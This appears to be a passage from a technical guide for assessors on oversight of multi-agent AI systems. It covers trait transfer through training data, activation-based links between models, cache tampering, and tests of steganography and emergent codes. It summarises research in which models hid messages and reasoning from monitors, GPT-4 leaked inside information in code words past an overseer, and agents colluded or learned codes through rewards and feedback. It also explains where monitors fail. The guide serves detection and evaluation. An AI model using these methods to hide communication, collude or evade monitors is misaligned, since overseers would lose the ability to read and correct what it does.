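The assessor should examine the source of the training data as carefully as its content, listing every model that wrote, selected, ranked or scored the examples and testing those models for unwanted traits. The assessor also needs the teacher's training history, because a teacher's behaviour does not fully predict what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents written to give them a preference. When they moved the statements of that preference from the end of each document to the start, the teachers were about equally biased but passed on the preference substantially less.

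Training data can pass a content filter and still transmit a trait. Madl removed the name of a commercial organisation from everything the student model learned to predict, but after training, the student's average probability of producing that name rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its earlier level. The preference had passed through related tokens. Filters remain useful for removing openly harmful material, and can catch some traces of a trait in ordinary text.

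Madl's test for predicting transfer before training measures whether the student's first training step points in the direction the teacher moved. It worked almost perfectly in a small network, with an AUROC of 0.997, but Madl found no method for language models that an assessor could safely rely on.

The remaining option is to compare behaviour before and after training. The assessor needs the original model, the trained student, and a control student trained the same way on data from a teacher without the trait. The control is needed because any fine-tuning can change a model's answers. The tests should use both the training system prompt and the one the model will have in deployment, since Nief and colleagues saw the effect disappear when the prompt changed.

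Direct questions can miss a trait that a student model has picked up from its teacher. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for a one-word favourite animal but kept mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in replies to everyday questions. Sampled answers can also be slow to show a change. In one of Feng's training runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand steps while the share of answers naming it stayed near zero. An assessor with access to token probabilities should therefore examine them directly.

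The trait may also appear in a different kind of task. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) studied students that could process images but had trained only on numbers. Their internal representations of unrelated images shifted towards the trait. The shift was between an eighth and a half as large as in a teacher with the trait in its system prompt.

Behaviour that appears only under certain conditions is harder to find. Madl trained students from a sycophantic teacher, one that agreed with users' false statements, and hid the words that marked agreement or correction. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and four kinds of audit missed it. Cloud and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Researchers often monitor those workings with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. If a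 behaviour appears only under conditions that nobody thinks to test, the record of which models produced the training data may be the only warning.

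## Messages sent as activations instead of text

When two models cooperate, the first usually turns its activations into a written message, and the second converts the message back into numbers. Some developers skip both conversions by building a link that passes the first model's activations directly into the second.

### Why developers skip the text

The main attraction is speed. A model can read a whole message at once but has to write it one token at a time. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) timed two small models and found that the sender took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message. Merging its stored activations into the receiver's instead took 0.09 seconds, which cut the whole exchange from 1.6 seconds to under half a second.

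Sending text also discards information. If a model puts 60% of the probability on "9" and 40% on "6", its message contains only one of them and doesn't show the receiver how close the choice was.

*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 methods for sending internal states. It finds that they suit closely linked agents with compatible models, when speed matters and no user needs to see the message. Text remains better when people must oversee the exchange or when the agents belong to different organisations. The methods need access to the models' inner workings, so researchers test them on open-weight models. An agent that can only write text and call tools through a company's service cannot set up such a link on its own.

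### Four designs

A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates it using the preceding text. Each layer's output is called a hidden state. Inside each layer, a step called attention computes a key and a value for every token. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and then draws on their values. Software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

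The earliest of the four designs is CIPHER, introduced in *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It removes the step that picks a token and sends the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by probability. In the example above, it sends 0.6 times the embedding of "9" plus 0.4 times that of "6". The receiver takes these averages as input in place of ordinary embeddings. Both models must divide text into the same tokens.

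In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) send a single hidden state from one model to another. The software pauses the receiver at layer 26, replaces the hidden state of the last token in its prompt with the sender's, and lets the receiver continue. In one test, the sender's prompt said that Alice was at the Acropolis of Athens, and the receiver had to name the country she was in. Two copies of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered 78% of such questions correctly when they communicated by hidden state and 69% when they used text. A single copy given both prompts got 84%.

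Cache-to-Cache sends the KV cache. Caches from different models are not interchangeable, so Fu and colleagues train a small network, the fuser, for each pair of models. Both models read the same question. The fuser converts the sender's cache into the receiver's format and adds the result to the receiver's own cache, in the layers where training showed that this helps. The two language models stay unchanged.

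*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, which also removes text from each agent's own reasoning. An agent feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, typically for 40 to 80 steps, without choosing any words. The software then places the agent's entire cache in front of the next agent's, layer by layer, and only the last agent writes text. The method requires no training, but the agents must be copies of the same model.

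| Design | Compatible models | Accuracy compared with text | Speed and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings, Pham and colleagues | Same tokens | 0.5 to 5 points higher | As many steps as text |
| One hidden state, Ramesh and Li | Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, also in mixed pairs | Higher on five of seven tests, equal on one, lower on one | Less than a quarter of the computation |
| Fused caches, Fu and colleagues | Different families and sizes, with a trained fuser | 3.1 to 5.4 points higher on average | 2.5 times faster on average, with no message tokens |
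| Shared working memory, Zou and colleagues | Copies of one model | 2.8% to 4.6% higher on average | At least 4 times faster on average, with 71% to 84% fewer tokens |

The averages include some tests on which text did better. On school mathematics, text scored 75% and Ramesh and Li's method scored 64%. The method's largest reported improvement, a relative gain of 27%, was a rise from 37% to 47% on 100 logic questions. When LatentMAS agents worked in a chain, individual results ranged from 1.6 points below text to 5.4 points above it.

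Work in 2026 has made the links more efficient and less dependent on identical models. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) aligns the caches of different Qwen3 models so that a receiver can use them without having seen the sender's input. In that setting, the method beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair. *HyLaT* (2026) mixes text with activations in the same exchange.

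Compatibility is still a limit. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that transferred activations met its test for a causal effect in only one of three pairs of small models. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) trained links between models that refine a whole text in several passes, and found no detectable benefit when it reused a link on a different kind of task without retraining.

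### How much a vector can carry

A hidden state in a medium-sized model might have 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits:

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits, so one vector could hold as much information as 3,900 tokens. Caches are larger because they hold keys and values for every token at every layer. In one system that Brito and Baquero (2026) tested in *When Latent Agents Lie*, agents transferred about 279 megabytes per question, nominally the capacity of 130 million tokens.

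These figures are upper limits on storage, and a receiver can use far less information. A model always computes the same activation vector from the same input. If the input is a 200-token prompt, there are at most as many possible vectors as possible prompts. At 17 bits per token, the vector can therefore carry no more than 3,400 bits about the prompt, and the receiver may already have much of that text.

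The receiver also has to be able to interpret the vector. Changing the last binary digit of each number would technically make a different message but would barely alter what the receiver does next. Zou and colleagues calculate that one step of hidden reasoning in Qwen3-8B can express as much as 377 tokens. Even this estimate, a tenth of the raw figure, depends on an assumption about how models represent meaning.

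Developers already discard much of what a cache contains. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a compression method that keeps only 10% to 20% of the token positions, and the method in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache of a single layer.

The prompt sets no limit if someone writes the numbers directly instead of letting the model compute them. A program that reads the raw digits could then recover nearly all 65,536 bits, but a receiving language model could not.

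### Whether the receiver uses the message

Higher accuracy does not prove that any particular information passed from the sender to the receiver. In Cache-to-Cache, the receiver alone answered 39.2% of one set of science questions correctly. It answered 52.6% correctly with a different model as the sender and 50.6% with a copy of itself as the sender, so most of the improvement did not depend on anything from the other model.

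Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by swapping messages, as an assessor would with text. They gave the sender a list pairing four made-up names with four made-up words, and asked the receiver which name went with a given word. The receiver could not see the list, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

With LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender's list was irrelevant to the question, accuracy fell to 23–25%. When the receiver got the cache from a different question, about 64% of its answers were the ones the wrong cache indicated, so it was still reading the cache.

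On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone, the same swap made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% on school mathematics whether it received the right cache or one from another problem. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with the cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to need a well-formed cache for the medical questions, even if it comes from a different question.

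Cheng and colleagues ran the private-list test on two other systems. With KVComm, which sends the caches of selected layers, accuracy was about 23% with a mismatched cache and 32% with the right one. They detected no transfer of the private facts with Cache-to-Cache, possibly because its fuser was trained on cases where both models had read the same text. They tested only one released version of Cache-to-Cache.

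Given these results, an assessor can infer little about what a link carries from a developer's benchmark gains. A link that appears to add nothing on a benchmark may still deliver private facts perfectly when the receiver lacks them.

### Opaque is not the same as covert

A link that the operator installed on purpose is opaque, because a monitor that reads text cannot read it, but it is not covert, because its existence is no secret and it carries what its designer intended. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* points out that this can weaken oversight even when nobody is malicious. Ordinary mistakes also become harder to trace, and *LatentLens* (2026) warns that they can spread from agent to agent without leaving any sign in the text.

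The link becomes covert when it carries something its designer did not intend, which can happen without any plan and is hard to notice because people cannot read the activations. An agent that writes a message can leave out a confidential instruction, but a LatentMAS cache covers everything the agent has read, including its own instructions. In the private-list test, the receiver got the facts although no model had chosen to send them. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* warns that being unreadable to people does not make such a channel private.

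Systems that send both text and activations need particular care, because the text may be accurate and still leave out what determined the receiver's decision.

### Translating activations into words

CIPHER's messages are the easiest to translate into text. Software replaces each averaged vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. In the "9" and "6" example, this would probably return "9" and lose the 40% chance of "6", which is the information CIPHER adds to text. Zou and colleagues built a debugging mode that converts LatentMAS's hidden reasoning into text so developers can look for errors.

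More general tools use a second language model as a translator. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained models to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. The software inserts the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, next to the question. Another kind of translator, the natural language autoencoder, writes a description of the activation.

These translations can suggest what an activation contains, but they aren't reliable records of it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, note that existing tools leave things out and make things up. Their method first reconstructs the text that produced the activation, then has a separate model answer questions about that text, so a person can inspect the reconstruction. It outperformed the strongest earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist and up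 to 9.3 points at recovering details.

Two translators can also disagree. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an oracle's answers and an autoencoder's descriptions of the same activations shared only a minority of their concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that an activation can contain a concept that a fine-tuned oracle fails to mention. A translation that omits a secret is therefore weak evidence that the secret is absent. A mention is not conclusive either, because the translator is itself a language model and may fill gaps with plausible guesses.

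An assessor can check a translation of the activations by sending it to the receiver in their place. If the receiver does the task equally well, the translation contains what the task required, though it may omit something that matters for a different task. Most current translators read hidden states, while LatentMAS and Cache-to-Cache send caches, so an assessor may have no ready-made tool for translating those messages.

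### Altered caches and planted codes

Brito and Baquero studied a system where several specialist agents each hold part of the evidence. Each specialist sends a coordinator a short written statement and its full cache, and a verifier checks the statements. On 65 questions with Qwen3-4B, the caches raised the share of exactly correct answers from 23% to 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. On 7,405 questions, the share rose from 24% to 45%.

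The researchers then altered one specialist's cache but left its written statement plausible. Some alterations reduced the coordinator's accuracy to almost zero, and checking the statements could not reveal the cause. In a test on 100 questions, a filter for caches of abnormal size rejected none of the altered ones, and accuracy fell from 47% to 16%. An unusual cache also may not indicate tampering, because an honest specialist's cache may stand out if it received evidence that the others did not.

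Digital signatures worked better against tampering. The sender's software computes a code from the cache, the accompanying statement and a secret key, and the receiver's software checks it. This check accepted all 774 untouched caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. *KVMARK* instead uses a fragile watermark, which breaks when someone changes the cache in transit. Neither method helps if the sender itself produces a harmful cache, since the signature on it will be valid.

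*Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026) also found that tampering did more damage at the handoff between agents than elsewhere, and that some of the tampering left measurable traces. The attacker in its tests already had access to the system's internal states. An outsider would first have to get that access.

The auction experiment in *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing collusion. The researchers instructed some bidding agents to keep prices down. They replaced one such agent's activations with a fixed code built to favour the lowest bid, and told the receiver to expect a private signal about strategy. Low bids became 56 to 63 percentage points more common in three model families and 17 points more common in a fourth. The comparison agents had neither the link nor the instructions, so the rise reflects both. Because the researchers supplied the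 code and prepared the receiver for it, the experiment shows what a link can carry but not whether agents would invent such a code.

Kaur and colleagues also built a monitor that learns what ordinary activation messages look like and checks whether an unusual one pushes the receiver towards a harmful action. Its AUROC averaged 0.993 when both agents came from the same model family and 0.854 when they did not. These scores cover collusion in public text as well as through the link, so they do not measure how well the monitor detects hidden messages alone. The monitor also needs a matched run for comparison, preferably one with the link blocked. An operator can provide such a run only with full control of the system.

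### What to ask about a link

The assessor should first ask the operator to list every route by which one model's internal states can reach another, including caches that agents share only to save computation. Liu separates this practice from communication because its purpose is different, but the receiving model attends to a reused cache in the same way as to one sent as a message.

The operator must also decide what to record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that even with text, no single log captures the reasoning behind a group's decision. Kaur and colleagues give each transfer an identifier that links the transmitted activations to the receiver's next public action, so an investigator can tell which message came before which decision. Keeping everything takes a lot of storage, since a thousand transfers of 279 megabytes fill 279 gigabytes. A smaller record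 would hold the sender's exact input, the model version and a digital fingerprint of the cache. The assessor could then recompute a sample of caches on a trusted copy of the model and compare them with those the sender transmitted, allowing for small rounding differences. A large discrepancy would mean that something other than the model's normal computation had shaped the message.

Finally, the assessor should ask whether the agents can do the task without the link, and have the operator test this. In the private-list experiment, the receiver also answered all 500 questions correctly when it got the list as text in its prompt. Brito and Baquero's agents did worse with text, but they could send only short statements, and longer ones might have made up some of the difference. For a fair test, the operator should let the agents write messages long enough to include what the receiver needs,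 then compare accuracy, time and cost with the link on and off. If the link mainly saves time, the operator can weigh that saving against the loss of a readable record.

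## Testing whether models can hide messages on request

The schemes for hiding a message in a model's choice of words rely on software that controls how each token is picked. An agent that can only write text has to hide the message in the sentences it composes. To test this, researchers ask a model to hide a message, then check whether a second model can recover it and whether a monitor notices. If the message is recovered and the monitor misses it, the model can hide messages, but the test doesn't show that it would do so unasked. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025) therefore also tests models in scenarios where they have a motive to hide their reasoning but no instruction to do so.

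### The procedure

1. The assessor picks a payload at random, along with an unrelated cover task such as giving travel advice.
2. The sender does the task and hides the payload in its answer, using either a supplied scheme or one of its own.
3. The receiver gets the answer and a description of the scheme, and tries to recover the payload.
4. A monitor that knows neither the scheme nor the payload rates how suspicious the answer looks. It also rates ordinary answers to the same tasks.
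5. The assessor compares the recovery rate with what guessing would achieve.

Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, used hidden messages of one to four words and at most 20 characters, drawn from 412 phrases. To rule out coincidence, they used software to search 1,500 of the answers for phrases that nobody had hidden there, and it found none.

The fewer possible values the payload has, the more often a receiver will get it right by guessing. With two possible values, it will be right half the time. If the payload is the result of a calculation, the model may also be able to work it out without writing anything down, so the right baseline is the same model's accuracy when it has to answer immediately.

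The monitor also needs to be tested. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to score answers for suspiciousness from 1 to 10. Ordinary answers averaged between 1.0 and 1.5, while answers with conspicuous insertions averaged between 7.0 and 9.9, so the monitor could at least tell these extremes apart. Its instructions were to ignore mistakes and messy writing, so measuring text quality requires a separate rating.

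### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) reports an early evaluation of this kind. In its threat model, agents exchange messages that an overseer can read, and a more powerful overseer can also alter the messages or inspect the agents' internal states. An agent's score is J = g + h, where g measures success at its main goal and h measures how well it follows the rules. If working together raises g, and h falls only when agents are caught, secret collusion gets the highest score. A badly chosen objective can therefore reward collusion even if no agent set out to deceive anyone.

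The researchers tested component skills separately before combining them. In one task, copies of a model had to settle on the same simple encoding scheme without communicating. In another, a model had to encode text in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and then decode it. In the combined test, the sender had to hide a secret word in a paragraph. The sender and receiver shared a piece of background text that the overseer lacked. A run counted as a success only if the receiver found the word and the overseer did not.

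| Model | Parameters | Copies chose the same simple scheme | Base64 encoded and decoded correctly | Word passed undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Not available | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 6% | 0% | 9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 8% | 0% | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 12% | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | Not given | 12% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | Not given | 56% | 92% | 26% |

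Success did not rise steadily with size. The larger Llama model has ten times as many parameters as the smaller one but was no better at passing the word, and Mixtral did better than the larger Llama with fewer parameters. GPT-4 stood out most in the component skills, where it could use Base64 almost reliably while weaker models could not use it at all. But GPT-4 could not do the mathematics behind perfectly secure schemes. It produced valid coupling tables up to 10 by 10, but found the most efficient table only in the 2-by-2 case.

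Motwani and colleagues gave the sender and receiver private background text because of a flaw they saw in an earlier OpenAI evaluation. In that evaluation, the overseer and the receiver were the same model with the same information, but the overseer first had to decide whether the text contained a secret. In practice, an operator could remove this difference by telling the overseer to assume that it did. A sender that succeeds in such a test may therefore have succeeded only because the overseer was not told that there was a secret.

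### Hiding a message or hiding the reasoning

Zolkowski and colleagues tested newer models in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), using the same kind of short phrase as the hidden message. Models generally could not hide the phrase from a monitor under ordinary conditions, but they could with extra help, such as an agreed scheme for hiding it. They also tested whether a model could hide its reasoning, which is harder because the model has to work out the content as it writes. An agent with this ability could make plans that a monitor would miss even if it read all of the agent's output.

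Their best evidence of hidden reasoning came from a task in which GPT-4.5 had to keep track of a state with two possible values as it changed. The model answered correctly 75.6% of the time when told to record the state in the first letters of its sentences, and 75.5% when told to use word counts. Without either instruction, it scored 72.1%.

Schulz and colleagues found that most of this kind of gain came from the prompts. The instructions for each scheme restated the task and explained how the state changed, while the baseline prompt did not. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they tried seven models of similar ability. Adding the missing explanation to the baseline prompt raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of the seven, without any encoding.

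Against this fairer baseline, the word-count scheme helped none of the models. The first-letter scheme still helped two, by 3.7 and 5.3 points in a larger follow-up. But the letters those two models wrote, once decoded, matched the correct states no more often than chance, so the models could not have been getting their answers from the hidden text. The researchers suspect that the instruction led the models to work through the problem one move at a time, but have not tested this.

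### Newer models and hidden reasoning

In July 2026, Schulz and colleagues ran prompting tests on eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with their usual private reasoning switched off. The tests used a puzzle about following a ball through ten moves among five cups. In the message test, the model was given the ball's ten positions and had to hide them in the formatting of an unrelated answer. In the hidden-reasoning test, it also had to work out the positions itself.

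Several models passed the message test with text that the monitor rated as innocuous. In the hidden-reasoning test, they typically encoded the first few positions correctly and then did no better than chance. No model located the ball more accurately with hidden reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. GPT-5.5 could hide a given message without any worked examples in the prompt, but its hidden reasoning did no better than its immediate answers with anywhere from zero to five examples.

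Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few positions internally and then wrote them down, which only requires hiding a message. To reason in hidden text, a model has to read back its last hidden value, update it and hide the result, all while writing a sensible answer about something else.

The exception was a packing problem, in which the model tries many combinations of items and reports the most valuable one that stays within a weight limit. The combinations are supposed to be arbitrary, so the model can use them to record hidden values without making the answer worse. GPT-5.5 tracked a two-valued state through 24 steps and gave the right final value 92% of the time. When it had to answer immediately, it was right 46% of the time, about the same as guessing. The other eight models in this test, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, lost track of the state before the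 end.

A monitor should therefore look closely at parts of an agent's work where many choices are equally good. Schulz and colleagues give variable names in code as an example.

### What training adds

A little training may bring out an ability that a prompt does not, so Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six open-weight models on answers with correctly hidden values. The models learned to hide a given message within 300 to 2,100 training steps. They took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps to learn hidden reasoning in six of the 11 combinations of model and task, and never learned it in the other five.

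Reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts instead of showing correct examples, produced a similar gap. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned to hide messages almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps. In the hidden-reasoning test, it encoded only 69% of the values correctly after 760 steps, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The packing problem was again easier. The same model learned to encode every value correctly in about 20 steps when the researchers rewarded each one. When they rewarded only the final answer, it learned nothing, but a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters reached 100% within 30 steps. The larger model also began recording the intermediate values correctly, although it earned no reward for them. The prompt described the encoding scheme, so the model did not have to invent a code.

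To check whether successful models were using their hidden notes, the researchers changed one value and let the model continue. A model that uses its notes should carry the error forward, while one that calculates without them should return to the right sequence. When the change came after the first three or four positions, no model returned to the right sequence. Most carried the error forward, and the rest produced values that matched neither sequence. This is good evidence that the models relied on the notes, though the altered text was unlike anything they had trained on.

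The type of scheme also matters. *StegoBench* (2026) fine-tuned models on 18 published schemes and found that training works when a scheme hides the message through choices about individual tokens. The evidence was strongest for schemes that substitute one word for another.

### Whether the sender or the receiver fails

If a receiver does not recover the payload, the sender may have failed to hide it or the receiver may have failed to read it. Tailor and colleagues distinguished these failures by writing software that takes the payload as input and checks whether it is in the text. They collected 7,200 answers from three models, using six encoding rules. Each model first tried to read its own messages.

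| Model | Own messages recovered | Alternating-initials rule followed | Payloads read from the same 158 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 262 of 400 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53% | 17 of 400 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89% | 338 of 400 | 157 |

Neither the sender nor the receiver was consistently the weaker role. The alternating-initials rule spells the hidden message in the first letters of every other sentence, so a 12-letter phrase needs at least 23 sentences. GPT-5.4 mini usually failed as a sender under this rule, and 337 of its 400 answers were too short.

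The failures in the last column are the receivers', because all three models read the same texts and the software had confirmed that the payload was there. Under the rule, the sender had to write the phrase in binary, but could choose how to represent the zeros and ones. In these texts, words with even and odd numbers of letters stood for the zeros and ones. Gemini wrote 153 of the texts, so familiarity with its own habits may partly explain its lead.

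Tailor and colleagues then gave the two weaker receivers 72 of Gemini's texts, covering six such patterns. Even with instructions on how and where to look, GPT-5.4 mini extracted the symbols perfectly from only 29 texts and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 31. When the researchers supplied the correct symbols, GPT-5.4 mini worked out all 72 messages and Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out 56. The receivers therefore struggled mainly with extracting the symbols, for example by counting letters, and much less with decoding them.

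One receiver's failure to find a payload does not prove that a text has none. The software found 168 payloads that the original receivers had missed. It can miss payloads too, because it checks only for patterns it has been programmed to find. Adding six patterns that the researchers had noticed in the answers raised the share of Gemini's texts with a confirmed payload from 43% to 71%, which moved Gemini from last place to first.

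Recovery rates can also overstate how accurately the receiver decodes a hidden phrase. When the researchers edited texts so that one letter of the phrase changed, Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the edited one in four. When they replaced the whole phrase, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini may have been correcting what looked like spelling mistakes, since it read "pcean trash" as "pecan trash". Random strings would be better for measuring accuracy, because a receiver cannot correct them by guessing the intended words.

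### How the tests mislead

When a model refuses to hide a message, it can look as if it is unable to. Schulz and colleagues left Claude models out of most of their prompting tests because these models often refused to try. If a model refuses 60 of 100 requests and succeeds in 30 of the other 40, its overall score is 30%, but it succeeds 75% of the time when it tries. An assessor needs both numbers because different wording may avoid the refusals. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, attempted the packing problem.

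Prompts can also give the model too much help. In a demonstration by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 played a financial adviser with inside information that it had orders not to share. It refused to reveal the information until the prompt included a list of code words that the user could see but the overseer could not. It then passed on the information in code. When the prompt said the overseer could see everything, GPT-4 refused again. This suggests that the model took the overseer's knowledge into account, but the researchers had supplied nearly all of the code.

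Even when the sender designs its own scheme, the test normally gives the receiver a description of it. Agents in real use would have to agree on a scheme themselves. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents with tools have implemented published schemes, so the main obstacle is agreeing on the exact details rather than technical skill.

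Claims that a message went undetected depend on the monitor. Schulz and colleagues used a monitor that had no description of the schemes, and they note that one with a description could decode most of the hidden text directly. The prompt and text matter as well. For one scheme, the monitor rated 91% of texts as innocuous in one setting and 64% in another, where the prompt mentioned hidden information. In Tailor and colleagues' tests, a monitor's AUROC was 0.98 for one pattern in Gemini's answers and 0.72 for another, so an average would hide a large difference.

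Finally, results go out of date quickly. All the models in Motwani and colleagues' table are several generations old, and Tailor and colleagues' main tests used small, fast models. The strongest model Schulz and colleagues tested was GPT-5.5, which they tried only with prompts because they could not afford larger training runs on such models. Dineen and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but in games where nobody supplied a code. An assessor should therefore repeat the test on the exact models in the system under review, with the tools and private reasoning they normally have.

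## Testing whether models form a code nobody gave them

Two agents that were never given a code can come to share one in three ways. They might already expect messages to mean the same things, training might have rewarded a code, or feedback during their work might teach them one. These routes leave different evidence, so an assessor needs a separate test for each.

### Choices that models already share

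In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described how people coordinate without communicating. Suppose two people win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but many people choose 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. It stands out, and each player expects it to stand out to the other.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models also converge on focal points. They used the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen agents made the same choice:

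CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of agents and m_j is the number that chose option j. Suppose ten agents choose among three options, and 6 pick the first, 3 the second and 1 the third. The index is (30 + 6 + 0)/90, or 0.4. Random choices would give one third on average, and with ten agents the index typically varies by about 0.07 by chance. An index of 0.4 is therefore weak evidence that these agents coordinated.

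The researchers gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told only to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, partly because they favoured centrally placed options while people also used cultural cues.

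Some of this agreement arises only because the models repeat themselves. Models from the same family coordinated better because their answers varied less. Extra reasoning did not help. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Two agents following that rule would disagree if they saw the list in different orders. An assessor can therefore test how much of their agreement depends on position by shuffling the options separately for each agent.

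To send a message, the sender and receiver need a shared mapping that gives each message a meaning. Agreeing on one answer is not enough. Dineen and colleagues asked fresh copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, in separate conversations, to match four values with four sentences, and openly told them to coordinate. If each side chose a mapping at random, they would agree on a quarter of the values on average.

The researchers then fixed the sender's mapping and tested a receiver that had not yet played a round. They used either the mapping both sides favoured or one chosen to conflict with their expectations.

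| Subject of the sentences | Agreement in separate conversations | Receiver's accuracy, favoured mapping | Receiver's accuracy, conflicting mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Times of day | 82% | 97% | 0% |
| Compass directions | 100% | 59% | 19% |
| Inspection results | 65% | 25% | 31% |

The compass sentences show that agreement in separate conversations does not guarantee success in the game. An assessor should therefore test for shared expectations with the prompts the agents use in the game.

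When agents' expectations match, they can support a large code. Two Sol agents choosing from 64 meaningless letter tags agreed on an average of 91% of the values over four games before exchanging anything. Alphabetical order may have been one basis for their agreement. A choice among 64 values carries 6 bits, as much as three messages in a four-value code. Agents don't have to learn such a code, so an assessor can't observe them learning it, but a monitor built on the same model may share their expectations and be able to read the code.

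### Codes that training rewards

Training can produce a code that nobody asked for when the reward is misspecified, meaning it reinforces behaviour the developer did not want. Suppose a developer rewards two agents whenever the second makes a correct prediction, and penalises them whenever a monitor finds a forbidden detail in the first agent's message. The developer wants the agents to manage without the detail. But if the detail improves the prediction, the agents earn the highest reward by passing it on in a code the monitor misses.

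Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) showed in *Hidden in Plain Text* that misspecified rewards can lead language models into unintended steganographic collusion. They used reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, and a second method that keeps the weights fixed. In the second method, as Dineen and colleagues describe it, separate learner models study batches of labelled examples and rewrite the acting agents' instructions.

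Where a convention is stored affects where an assessor should look for it. If it is in the weights, every copy of the model has it from the first message. If it depends on rewritten instructions, it should disappear when the operator restores the original ones, and an assessor can compare successive versions to see when it arose. In both cases, the assessor needs to examine the reward as well as the messages, to check whether the agents would score higher if forbidden information got through.

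Mathew and colleagues designed their methods to elicit hidden messages reliably, so their results show that a bad reward can produce a code, but not how often ordinary training does.

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (McCarthy, Skaf and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a single model. When training penalised certain written reasoning, the model learned to encode that reasoning instead.

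### Learning from one bit per round

In the main experiments by Dineen and colleagues, the models are given no code, and their weights and instructions don't change. In the simpler version, the sender sees one of four secret values and is told to keep it confidential. It then chooses one of four harmless summaries of an inspection report. All four give the same facts, and software shuffles their order every round. The receiver sees the chosen summary and guesses the secret. Both agents then learn whether the guess was right, which is one bit of feedback. The receiver never sees the secret, even after a wrong guess, and the agents have no other way to communicate.

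A code can form because each agent remembers its earlier rounds. Suppose the secret is 2, the sender happens to choose summary C, and the receiver happens to guess 2. Both agents' records now link C with 2 and a success. If both repeat what worked, C means 2 from then on. There are 24 ways to match four summaries one-to-one with four secrets, and any of them works as long as both agents use it.

The researchers ran 15 games of 24 rounds for each of nine pairings of models. Six pairings finished above the 25% accuracy expected from guessing, and the best, with Sol in both roles, reached 95%. Accuracy also depended on which model played which role. In a follow-up of 30 games, Sol recovered 65% of the secrets when Claude Sonnet 5 was the sender. With the roles reversed, accuracy was exactly 25%, because Sonnet made the same guess on every final check.

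Several controls show that the agents learned the code during the game. In 20 games between Sol agents, the researchers copied both agents' histories after round eight, when accuracy was 54%, and continued each game in two versions, one with feedback and one without. By round 24, accuracy had risen to 88% with feedback but only to 58% without it, a change small enough to be due to chance. In games between Sonnet and Sol, replacing the true feedback with scores drawn at random from earlier rounds left accuracy at chance level.

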